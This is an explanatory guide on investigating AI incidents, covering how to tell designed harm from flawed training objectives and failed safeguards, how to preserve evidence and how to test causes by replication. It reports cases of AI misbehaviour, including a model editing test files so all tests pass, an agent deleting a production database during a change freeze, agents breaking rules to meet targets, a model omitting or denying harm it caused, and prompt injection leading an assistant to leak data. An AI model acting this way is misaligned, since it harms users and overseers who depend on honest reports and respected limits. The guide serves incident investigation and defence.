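# How to tell whether an AI system's harmful behaviour was designed, learned from a flawed objective, or let through by a failed safeguard

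## Three explanations for a harmful outcome

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

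People usually explain an AI system's harmful behaviour in one of three ways: its makers intended the behaviour or knew it would happen and went ahead, its training rewarded the wrong thing, or a safeguard that should have stopped the behaviour failed. Each explanation calls for a different repair. For example, a filter does little if a company's managers wrote the harmful instruction themselves, because they can also switch the filter off.

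Investigators seldom have much information to start with. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. News stories supply some of the missing information, but Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, point out that they usually describe the outcome and rarely the mechanism.

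### How a deployed system is made

A product such as a customer-service assistant is made of parts that different people add at different times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

Developers first pretrain the model, a large neural network, on huge amounts of text and other data, from which it learns general patterns of language and fact. Post-training then narrows the model's behaviour, which until this point is not tailored to any particular job. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, and they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is the program, model or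 person that scores answers during training or later testing. It can only score something measurable, such as a user's approval or a passed test. This measurable stand-in for what the developers want is called a proxy. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which investigators can later use to see when a behaviour first appeared.

An operator, often a different company from the developer, then deploys the model. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions. Safeguards are measures, inside or outside the model, meant to prevent, block or detect harmful behaviour. They include filters, limits on permissions, monitors that read the logs, and training the model to refuse certain requests.

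Each run leaves a transcript of its messages and tool calls. The transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, if the company keeps that text.

Each of the three explanations points to a different part of the system. Evidence of design is found in system prompts, specifications and staff decisions. A flawed objective is found in the grader, and its effects are found in the trained network. Failed safeguards are found in filters, permissions, monitors and their settings, except for refusal training, which is a safeguard that developers build by training the model. When a model answers a request it should have refused, "the safeguard failed" and "the training fell short" can therefore describe the same fact.

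### Behaviour that the makers chose

Designed behaviour is behaviour that the makers specified, or knew of and chose to keep. "Makers" here takes in developer and operator alike.

The simplest explanation is that the system was designed to cause the harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of apps made to produce nude images of people without their consent. She also cites accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search rankings to favour their own products at the expense of competing sellers.

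Harm is designed in a weaker sense when it is a known and accepted side effect. Nobody set out to cause it, but tests or complaints revealed it, and the makers kept the behaviour because it served another purpose. The sense is weaker still when the harm was foreseeable but nobody examined it. For example, Starbucks deployed a scheduling algorithm that fitted shifts to predicted store traffic. Workers' schedules changed constantly at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship; it had failed to take its workers' needs into account.

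An effect that nobody examined was not designed, because nobody chose it, though it may deserve as much blame. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, a range that the law divides more finely. Outsiders can rarely see how a company reached its decisions, so she counts a case as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. This is a reasonable default for a public database, but it makes the number of recorded cases of design depend partly on how much companies reveal. An investigator with access to internal records should not use that default.

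### Behaviour that came out of training

Proxy optimisation is training or selection that raises a proxy while worsening what it stands for. A likely case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, after which the model flattered its users and agreed with them too readily. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's hypothesis that changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but may together have tipped the model towards flattery. User approval is a proxy for usefulness, but people often approve of answers that agree with them.

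A closely related problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's makers did not intend. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test file meant to check its code so that every test passed.

Goal misgeneralisation looks similar from outside, but the reward in training was correct and the model still ended up pursuing a wrong goal in new situations. In the standard example, a video-game agent earns its reward only by collecting a coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level. The agent learns to run right, and when someone moves the coin, the agent runs past it.

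In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) set three conditions for the term to apply. The model must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, its behaviour there must not fit the intended goal, and the behaviour must fit some other goal. A model that merely breaks down does not qualify. The model need not have a "desire" or any inner representation of a goal, because the definition concerns which task the behaviour solves well.

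One experiment shows how to tell the two apart. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot showed the way. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it even as its reward fell further and further below zero. The grader penalised this behaviour, whereas under proxy optimisation it would have rewarded it. Someone investigating an incident can therefore check what score the original grader would have given the harmful behaviour.

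The repairs differ as well. In another of the experiments, agents in a small grid world earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes with the same reward did not. Broader training fixed this fault, whereas fixing a bad proxy requires changing how behaviour is scored. Some systems will need both repairs, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from it.

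### Behaviour that a safeguard let through

"The safeguard failed" is too vague for a finding. At the time of the harm a safeguard can be in any of five states:

- *Absent.* Nobody built one. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had a standing instruction to change nothing, and it also held working credentials for the live data. No technical barrier backed the instruction up.
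- *Switched off.* The safeguard exists, and someone disabled it for a test, to save money or by accident.
- *Misconfigured.* It runs with the wrong settings, like a filter that checks only English text in a shop with Spanish-speaking customers.
- *Defeated.* Someone got round it. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful output, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.
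- *Working as built but inadequate.* It did everything its makers specified, and that was too little. Hoffmann cites US road-safety investigators who found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact.

Developers increasingly stack safeguards so that one failure does less damage, a practice they call defence-in-depth. When harm gets through several layers, an investigator therefore needs an entry for each layer, and their states may differ.

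### Two questions

Design and training explain why the system behaved as it did, and the state of the safeguards explains why nothing stopped it. A complete account needs both, so investigators who find one still need to look for the other.

Ezell and colleagues similarly describe a chain of causes, in which features of the system and conditions around it lead to errors in the agent's processing, and those errors lead to the harm. In their example, an agent reads a web page containing malicious text and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious text and the lack of any check on incoming text are both causes that someone could remove. Each is a contributing cause, meaning that the harm would have been absent or less likely without it.

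Incident databases differ on whether one incident can be assigned several mechanisms. Hoffmann allows this, so her totals exceed the number of incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives each incident a single primary failure, the one closest to the harm. Its counts therefore add up to the number of incidents, which is convenient for statistics. In an investigation, however, choosing the closest cause tends to favour whatever failed last, often a safeguard, and the record may omit why the system behaved as it did.

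The questions also overlap. If a manager switches off a safeguard knowing what it has been blocking, the makers have chosen to go without that protection.

### A shop assistant that talks customers out of refunds

In an invented case, an online shop runs an AI assistant, and customers who are entitled to refunds keep leaving the chat without one. The assistant stresses how long refunds take, offers vouchers, and asks whether the customer is really sure. The transcripts look alike in all the versions below.

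In the first version, the assistant's system prompt contains an instruction to discourage refunds. In the second, the assistant was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave points for each ticket closed quickly, and a ticket closes faster when the customer gives up than when a refund has to wait for the warehouse. In the third, a policy checker was off. The checker is a separate program that compares each draft reply with the shop's refund policy and blocks the ones that violate it.

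| What the investigator checks | Told to discourage refunds | Rewarded for closing tickets | Policy checker off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and staff messages | A line about refunds, and people discussing it | Silence on refunds, much talk of closing rates | Silence on refunds, perhaps a note about the checker |
| Same model without the shop's prompt | The behaviour stops | The behaviour persists | Depends on why the model drafts such replies |
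| Checkpoints from before reinforcement learning | Follow the prompt's line too | Show the behaviour rarely or never | Reveal nothing about the checker |
| Training grader, rerun on the bad transcripts | No special preference for them | Scores them above honest refunds | Depends on why the model drafts such replies |
| Date on which complaints begin | The edit to the prompt | The release of the newly trained model | The day the checker stopped |
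| Other kinds of request | Little change | Warranty claims and complaints suffer too | Whatever else the checker used to block gets through |
| Checker's log | No checker, or rules that permit the replies | No checker, or rules that permit the replies | Blocked replies up to a date, then nothing |

Two cells in the column for the missing checker are marked "depends" because the checker being off explains how the replies reached customers, but not why the model drafted them. The other rows describe tendencies, so each finding only makes an explanation more or less likely.

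A more troublesome version gives the assistant a target, such as "Keep the refund rate below 4%", but no order. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, running 12 models through 40 simulated workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Each task had two wordings, with everything else held fixed. One demanded the result and the other only mentioned what a good result would bring, but neither asked the agent to break a rule.

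Judges found deliberate violations in 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Softening the demand to a mention helped only somewhat. Grok-4.20, the worst model, broke the rules in 69.2% of runs under the demand and 56.4% under the mention. GPT-5.5 broke them more often under the mention (25.0%) than under the demand (17.5%), but with 40 runs per wording, the difference is only three runs and is probably due to chance.

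These figures come from staged tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen in real shops. But they do show that an investigator can't rule out the system prompt as a cause just because it contains no harmful instruction. They also expose a gap in the scheme, because the target is a proxy but appears in the prompt, and the model may never have been trained on it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The paper classifies this as a failure of the agent. An investigator could equally attribute it to the operator's choice of target, but a better finding would name both the target and the model's response to it.

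All three explanations can be true of the same shop. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to close tickets, a manager saw the complaints in March and decided to accept them, and a software update in April disabled the checker. The behaviour began in training, became designed in March, and reached more customers from April. To separate these causes, an investigator needs a matched control, which reproduces the incident's conditions except for the suspected cause.

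### Rival explanations to keep open

These three explanations apply only if the system actually did what was reported. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of incidents with AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, and found two that were contradicted by the reports' own sources. One was a headline about an agent that had supposedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

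If the system did cause the harm, the reason may be a plain error that involves no flawed proxy. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, and it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme, and neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that investigators should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, rather than automatically blame the objective. In the refund case, an assistant that simply misreads dates should wrongly grant some refunds as well as wrongly deny others.

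A hazard in the environment is easy to overlook because nothing in the AI system itself looks broken. According to the report on the Replit incident, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In the reconstruction, routine testing wipes the production records. The equivalent in the shop example would be an outdated refund policy in the folder the assistant consults.

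Such hazards seem to be common. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that did real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Only 2 involved injected instructions, the attack that dominates researchers' demonstrations. Language models assigned the labels, but a second labelling agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72 incidents. The catalogue also draws on public reports, so it would leave out any attack that nobody noticed, which is a larger reason for doubt.

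An outsider can also cause harm deliberately, through misuse, injected instructions or tampered training data. In misuse, the user intends the harm. In 2023, for example, members of the forum 4chan used a voice-synthesis model from the company ElevenLabs to generate hateful speech in celebrities' voices. Injected instructions reach the system through material it reads while working. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an email with hidden commands caused Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant to reveal a user's sensitive information. Tampered training data plants the behaviour before the model is finished, so it can look like an unintentional training error. An investigator who finds the behaviour in the trained network therefore still has to check where the training examples came from.

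An unauthorised change is the explanation most easily confused with design. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a modification of the system prompt. The modified prompt contained an explicit instruction, as did the prompt of the shop that told its assistant to discourage refunds. To tell whether the makers chose an instruction, an investigator needs the prompt's text and also a record of who made the edit and who approved it.

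### Where three explanations are too few

CSET's classification provides a check on the scheme because Hoffmann derived it from more than 200 real incidents and then tried it on a random sample of 200 others. She lists six mechanisms of harm. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which occurs when a system that works as intended does damage in the setting where it is deployed.

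Her list is coarser than the three-way division in one respect. Its largest group, AI failure, contains 89 of the 200 incidents and covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. That group would include a model that learned from a bad proxy, one that learned a wrong goal from a good reward, and one that miscalculates, although each needs a different repair. In other respects, the three-way division is too coarse.

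It groups developers and operators together as "makers", although one may intend a harm that the other knows nothing about. Hoffmann distinguishes harm by design from misuse by whether the developer or the user intended the harm, but she could not tell which applied in 48 of her 200 incidents because outsiders could not identify the underlying model.

Integration harm also fits the three explanations badly. At Starbucks nothing broke and, as far as anyone knows, nobody meant to harm the workers. The facts support both calling the result an unexamined effect of design and saying that labour cost was a poor proxy for a well-run shop.

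Human oversight is also a weak spot, because describing a human reviewer as a safeguard that was "working as built but inadequate" leaves out most of what can go wrong. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English exams on behalf of British visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result was invalidated, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government then cancelled visas. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers trusted the machine too much, whereas some American doctors follow an opioid risk score because they fear losing their licences if they overrule it. Training might help reviewers who defer out of habit, but it would do little for doctors who defer out of fear.

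Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any set of categories can be exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative. They accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, an older scheme they describe, partly addresses this by marking each label "known" or "potential", so an investigator can record a suspected cause without claiming to have proved it.

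## Securing the evidence and reconstructing events

Investigators need to copy the system as it was when the harm happened before they try to explain its behaviour, because parts of it may be lost within hours. Operators edit prompts, developers replace models, and logging software deletes old files.

### What to copy in the first hours

Ten items deserve copying. Those near the top tend to change or disappear soonest.

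| Item | What to copy | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Messages, tool calls and results, retrieved documents, and any chain of thought | All three explanations |
| Safeguard settings and alerts | Filters, monitors and thresholds in force, what they blocked, who received each alert | Failed safeguard; also design, if someone read the alerts and let the behaviour continue |
| System prompt | The full text sent to the model, with the author and approver of each edit | Design, or an unauthorised change |
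| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), random seed, reasoning effort | Nothing directly, but a rerun of the incident needs them |
| Tool permissions | Accounts, credentials and data within the system's reach | Failed safeguard, especially an absent barrier |
| Exact model version | Version identifier, build of the harness, type of server that answered | Whether the fault lies in the trained model or in the software running it |
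| Change history | Every change to model, prompt, harness, safeguards and servers, with times and reasons | All three, since a cause must come before its effect |
| Graders | Scoring code, scoring models, instructions to human raters, past scores | Flawed objective |
| Checkpoints | Saved models from before and after each stage of training | Flawed objective |
| Design documents | Specifications, test results, risk assessments, staff messages | Design, including side effects that the makers knew of and accepted |

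*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how fast it decays. The working memory of the chips that run the model is lost first, because the next request may overwrite it. Next is the assembled context, which is the prompt, conversation and retrieved documents combined into the full text the model received. It is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Logs, document stores and agents' saved memories last longer, and trained models and their training data last longest. But the developer usually holds the durable evidence, and whoever first noticed the harm can't access it. A company that deploys someone else's model should copy its own records at once and ask the developer the same day to preserve the rest.

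Evidence can vanish even from a machine that the investigator controls. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, performed one action at a time and compared disk images taken before and after each. Session transcripts were the richest source, and they survive deletion within OpenClaw because it only renames the file. Runtime logs are far more fragile. OpenClaw deletes any older than 24 hours when it starts, so restarting a misbehaving agent can destroy evidence about it. OpenClaw also keeps a register of subagents, the helpers that an agent launches for parts of a task, but by default it clears entries 60 minutes after creating them. It never stores the assembled context given to the model, though investigators can partly rebuild it from configuration backups and from the transcript's record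 of files the agent read or wrote.

The investigator should note who made each copy and when, and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

### Matching evidence to causes

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields into a framework that links each possible cause to the information needed to test it. They sort causes into three categories:

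- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the code of the harness.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular occasion: the task, the tools and the information the agent met. For example, a customer-support agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests kept it from looking up the customer's orders.
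- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term implies nothing about a human-like mind.

A coding assistant adding payments to a website could make any of the four kinds of cognitive error. It might overlook existing code, mistake a subscription for a one-time payment, build its own card form when a safer one was available, or leave out error handling.

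The information investigators need also falls into three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. User prompts and web pages help identify contextual factors, and change logs help identify system factors. The model's reasoning and actions bear on all three categories of factors. Because full logs often contain private data, Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs, the exact version and a description of the tools in the incident report. They would have developers and deployers keep the full logs of every component, and records of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, in case investigators ask for them.

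Public information about EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, was enough to identify a factor in each category. The harness failed to filter the email or block the outgoing data, an attacker placed the email in the inbox, and the agent obeyed the commands in it. But the agent may have mistaken the commands for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories didn't include the intermediate prompts and reasoning needed to tell which happened, or the change logs needed to judge Microsoft's repair.

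The framework covers flawed objectives and failed safeguards well, listing an undesirable proxy goal under feedback and poor filtering under the harness, but it has no entry for intent. It includes system prompts that are underspecified or "inadvertently" encourage bad behaviour, but not those that do so deliberately, as when the shop told its assistant to discourage refunds. Sidhu and colleagues fill much of this gap by asking organisations to preserve registers of assumed risks, design changes made after release, and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions.

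### Building the timeline

A timeline should give separate dates for the first harmful decision, the first missed alert and the first harm. The first harmful decision is the earliest choice, by a person or the system, that led to the harm. The first missed alert is the earliest warning that reached someone able to act but did not lead to an adequate response.

Suppose that, in the version of the refund shop where all three explanations are true, customers began losing refunds in February. The ticket-closing grader was in place before launch, so it can explain all the losses. The manager's decision to carry on can explain only the losses from March onward, and the missing checker only those from April onward. If a warning had arrived before February, a proper response might have prevented all the harm.

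The record of alerts should include complaints as well as automated warnings. In a study of failures in generative AI cloud services, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. Investigators should also define what each date refers to. For example, the European Commission's reporting template requests the date an incident ended without specifying whether that means the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. Investigators can avoid false precision by marking each date as known, estimated or unknown.

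With an agent, the investigator works backwards from the harmful action to whatever prompted it, which may be a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert warn that a subagent's transcript labels instructions from the parent agent as "user", so a careless reader could blame a person for something no person asked for. They also recommend comparing sources, since a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may indicate tampering. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found gaps and alterations in the records when they studied the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face.

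### Server faults that looked like a changed model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models. Retraining the models or deliberately cutting computing costs could also have caused such a decline.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers so that they occasionally favoured very unlikely words, and a user who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the reply.

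The last bug was the hardest to find. Anthropic had rewritten the code that picks each word and removed an old workaround that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This fault sometimes excluded the most likely word from the choices. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests were processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

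The bugs differed in where and when they appeared and in their symptoms, which helped to tell them apart. The stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service, not when the same models ran on other companies' clouds. A fault in the trained network should appear wherever the model runs, so the other clouds served as a rough matched control. For the compiler fault, engineers wrote a small test program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the specialised chips. They then reversed the change for one model after another. They did this for Sonnet 4 too, although they never reproduced the fault there, and it remains uncertain whether that model was affected.

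Anthropic was slow to detect the bugs. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs overlapped, and the routing error tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine. A change history covering servers as well as models would have shown the two events together.

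Outsiders had much less evidence. In notices collected as *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had found and resolved two bugs, and said the routing error had ended on 4 September. According to the later postmortem, there were three bugs, and the routing repair did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. The postmortem is also Anthropic's account of its own failure, and it gives two different dates for the change to the word-picking code. Its technical detail makes the bugs credible, but its assurance that Anthropic never lowers quality to cope with demand is harder for outsiders to check.

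A similar episode followed in spring 2026 in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Anthropic first confirmed that the models worked normally when customers used them without the harness. It then removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop. Staff had struggled to reproduce the deletion bug because two unrelated experiments masked it, one of them running only inside the company, so investigators need the exact build that the public used.

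Lowering the default reasoning level was a designed change, because Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and it accepted them in exchange for speed. The deletion bug was an error. Users experienced both as a less capable model.

### What each investigator can obtain

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access includes the trained model, its training data and the training process. Grey-box access covers the deployment, with its logs, prompts and tool calls. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. The level depends on what someone holds in a given case, so a regulator may begin with black-box access and obtain more later.

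| Investigator | Usually obtains | Design | Flawed objective | Failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Outputs, complaints, public documents | Only if a prompt or internal message becomes public | Can show a pattern, but not what training rewarded | Can show that harm got through, but rarely why |
| Customer that deploys the model | Its own prompts, logs, permissions and staff messages | Can test its own part | Can rerun the model without its prompt, but has no grader or checkpoints | Can test its own safeguards |
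| Regulator | Public material and whatever it can compel | Can test both companies, if it obtains their records | Possible with graders, checkpoints and technical staff | Possible if logs and settings survive |
| Developer | Model, graders, checkpoints, training data, its own logs and messages | Can test its own part, but judges itself | Best placed | Can test its own safeguards, but may not see the customer's |

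Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured. The developer links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether it came from the model or from its inputs. It also learns that the developer has since updated the model. The paper grades the firm's findings as medium confidence, the developer's as high and the regulator's as low.

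Access alone doesn't justify the high grade. The same paper warns that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. White-box access to a model also doesn't provide all the evidence, because the developer of the shop's assistant would not normally hold the shop's staff messages or its policy checker's log. Telling all three explanations apart will often require records from both companies.

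### How evidence disappears

A developer can update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation, and an outsider may be unable to tell. Recording the version name helps only a little. During the 2025 bugs, for example, different servers could handle requests to Sonnet 4 differently. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, investigators lack a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and servers used to produce it.

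Retention periods vary widely even within one company. Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs from programmers who use its models directly within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Under the zero-retention agreements described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't store them after replying, whereas transcripts of organisations' sessions on users' own machines are kept for six years by default. Anthropic requires organisations without retention to switch it on before they can use certain designated models. Customers can also destroy evidence by changing a single setting. Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* warns that shortening the retention period immediately schedules older data for permanent deletion. An operator that suspects an incident should suspend routine deletion and leave its retention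 settings unchanged.

Repairing a system before copying it can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Staff have good reason to stop a harmful system quickly, but they can usually save the prompt, settings and logs before they edit anything, or disconnect the system and leave it intact. After a serious incident, the EU's AI Act says a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes (European Commission, *Article 73*).

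Privacy limits the use of even well-kept records. Complete transcripts may expose people uninvolved in the incident, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal details from supposedly anonymised data. Redaction protects those people but can also remove the sentence that triggered the agent's harmful behaviour. One compromise is to keep the full record under restricted access and circulate a redacted copy, with a note of what kind of material is missing.

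## Reproducing the behaviour and testing one suspected cause at a time

An investigator who has copies of the model, prompt, settings and tools can run the system again and see whether the harm recurs. They can then remove one suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and compare the two sets of runs.

### Why one rerun proves little

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The differences grow with an agent, because an early choice, such as which file to open, determines what the model reads next. If an assistant wrongly refuses a refund in one conversation out of five, a single rerun will miss the fault four times out of five, and an investigator who stops there may conclude that the customer was mistaken.

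A rerun that reproduces the harm proves only that the harm can occur under those conditions. If the shop's assistant talks a second customer out of a refund, the cause could still be the system prompt, the training or an outdated policy document, because all three were present both times.

Replaying an agent's recorded commands is even less useful, because it repeats the actions without running the model that produced them. For example, the commands that deleted a database will also delete a copy of it. To test a suspected cause, investigators have to run the model in the same situation many times, both with that cause and without it.

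### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues built a framework, ROGUE-AI, that does this for public reports about AI agents. They treat each report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment (the suspected cause), an action by the agent, and the resulting harm. Using invented data, they then build two offline versions of the environment, one with the hazard and a matched control without it.

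In their version of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo app during a freeze on changes. The project's instructions mention the database shared with the live site, and setting up the tests recreates a table in it. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

The effect of the hazard on a particular model is the difference between two probabilities:

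*effect = Pr[harm | cause present] − Pr[harm | cause removed]*

If a model did harm in 60% of runs with the shared database and 5% without it, the database would have raised the rate of harm by 55 percentage points. The experimenter has to change the suspected cause directly, because observing it can mislead. Suppose the refund shop switched off its policy checker only during busy sales. Complaints would rise whenever the checker was off, even if the rush caused all of them. An investigator can avoid this problem by switching the checker off in a copy of the system.

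A replication has to meet five conditions before it tests the claim in the report.

| Condition | What it requires | How Wang and colleagues check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of behaving leads to the harm when the hazard is present | A script that acts recklessly, and a model told to do the same, must cause the harm |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of behaving leads to the harm in the control | Reckless runs in the control must end without harm |
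| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Software compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | An agent doing the task normally meets the hazard, under no stronger inducement than the report describes | A model from another company walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details | A record ties each element to a sentence in the report |

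If the replica can reach the hazard, the harm can't occur without it, and the runs being compared differ in nothing else, then comparing harm rates with and without the hazard gives an unbiased estimate of its effect in the replica. Whether that estimate applies to the real incident depends on whether the replica reaches the hazard by a natural path and how closely it matches the incident report.

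A replication can easily lose fidelity by accident, since one added sentence about a deadline could push an agent into taking risks. Wang and colleagues found four replications in which the agent's input contained a scoring or deadline sentence that was not in the reports. When they removed the sentence and reran those replications, harm occurred in 27 of 57 runs, compared with 27 of 59 with the sentence, so the sentence had made little difference.

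Software determines whether harm occurred by inspecting the files, database rows and sent messages after each run. The agent's own account is less reliable. In 77 of the 136 runs in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an investigator runs a system 15 times with the suspected cause and 15 times without it, and harm occurs in 8 runs with the cause and in none without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the cause makes no difference. In that case, the 8 harmful runs would be a random selection from all 30. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose 8 runs from 30, and in 6,435 of them all 8 come from the group with the cause. The p-value is 6,435 divided by 5,852,925, or about 0.001.

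If harm occurs in only 3 of the 15 runs, the same calculation gives 455 divided by 4,060, or about 0.11. That result is too weak to establish the suspected cause, but it is no reason to rule it out.

| Harm with the cause | Harm without it | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | just under 0.05 |
| 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.001 |

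The test is one-sided because the claim is that the cause makes harm more likely. A small p-value is a poor measure of how much more likely the cause makes it. Harm in 8 of 15 runs is a rate of 53%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

Fifteen runs without harm are also weak evidence that the harm is rare. When *n* runs produce no harm, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, has an upper limit of 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). That limit is about 20% for 15 runs and about 11% for 30. An investigator would need roughly 380 runs without harm to bring it down to 1%.

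Many serious faults are too rare to show up reliably in a few reruns. An assistant that wrongly refuses one refund request in a thousand would do so about 1,000 times in a million requests, yet 15 reruns would have only about a 1.5% chance of catching the fault. When harm is this rare, it makes more sense to start from the transcript of a real failure and rerun the step where the assistant went wrong.

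Testing many suspected causes produces false alarms. If 100 of them have no effect, about five will still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust their p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the causes it flags.

Pooling results from different models can also mislead. If five models are run three times each and harm occurs in 3 of the 15 runs, one model may have failed every time while the other four never did. A company that uses only one of those models needs that model's separate result.

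### What the replications found

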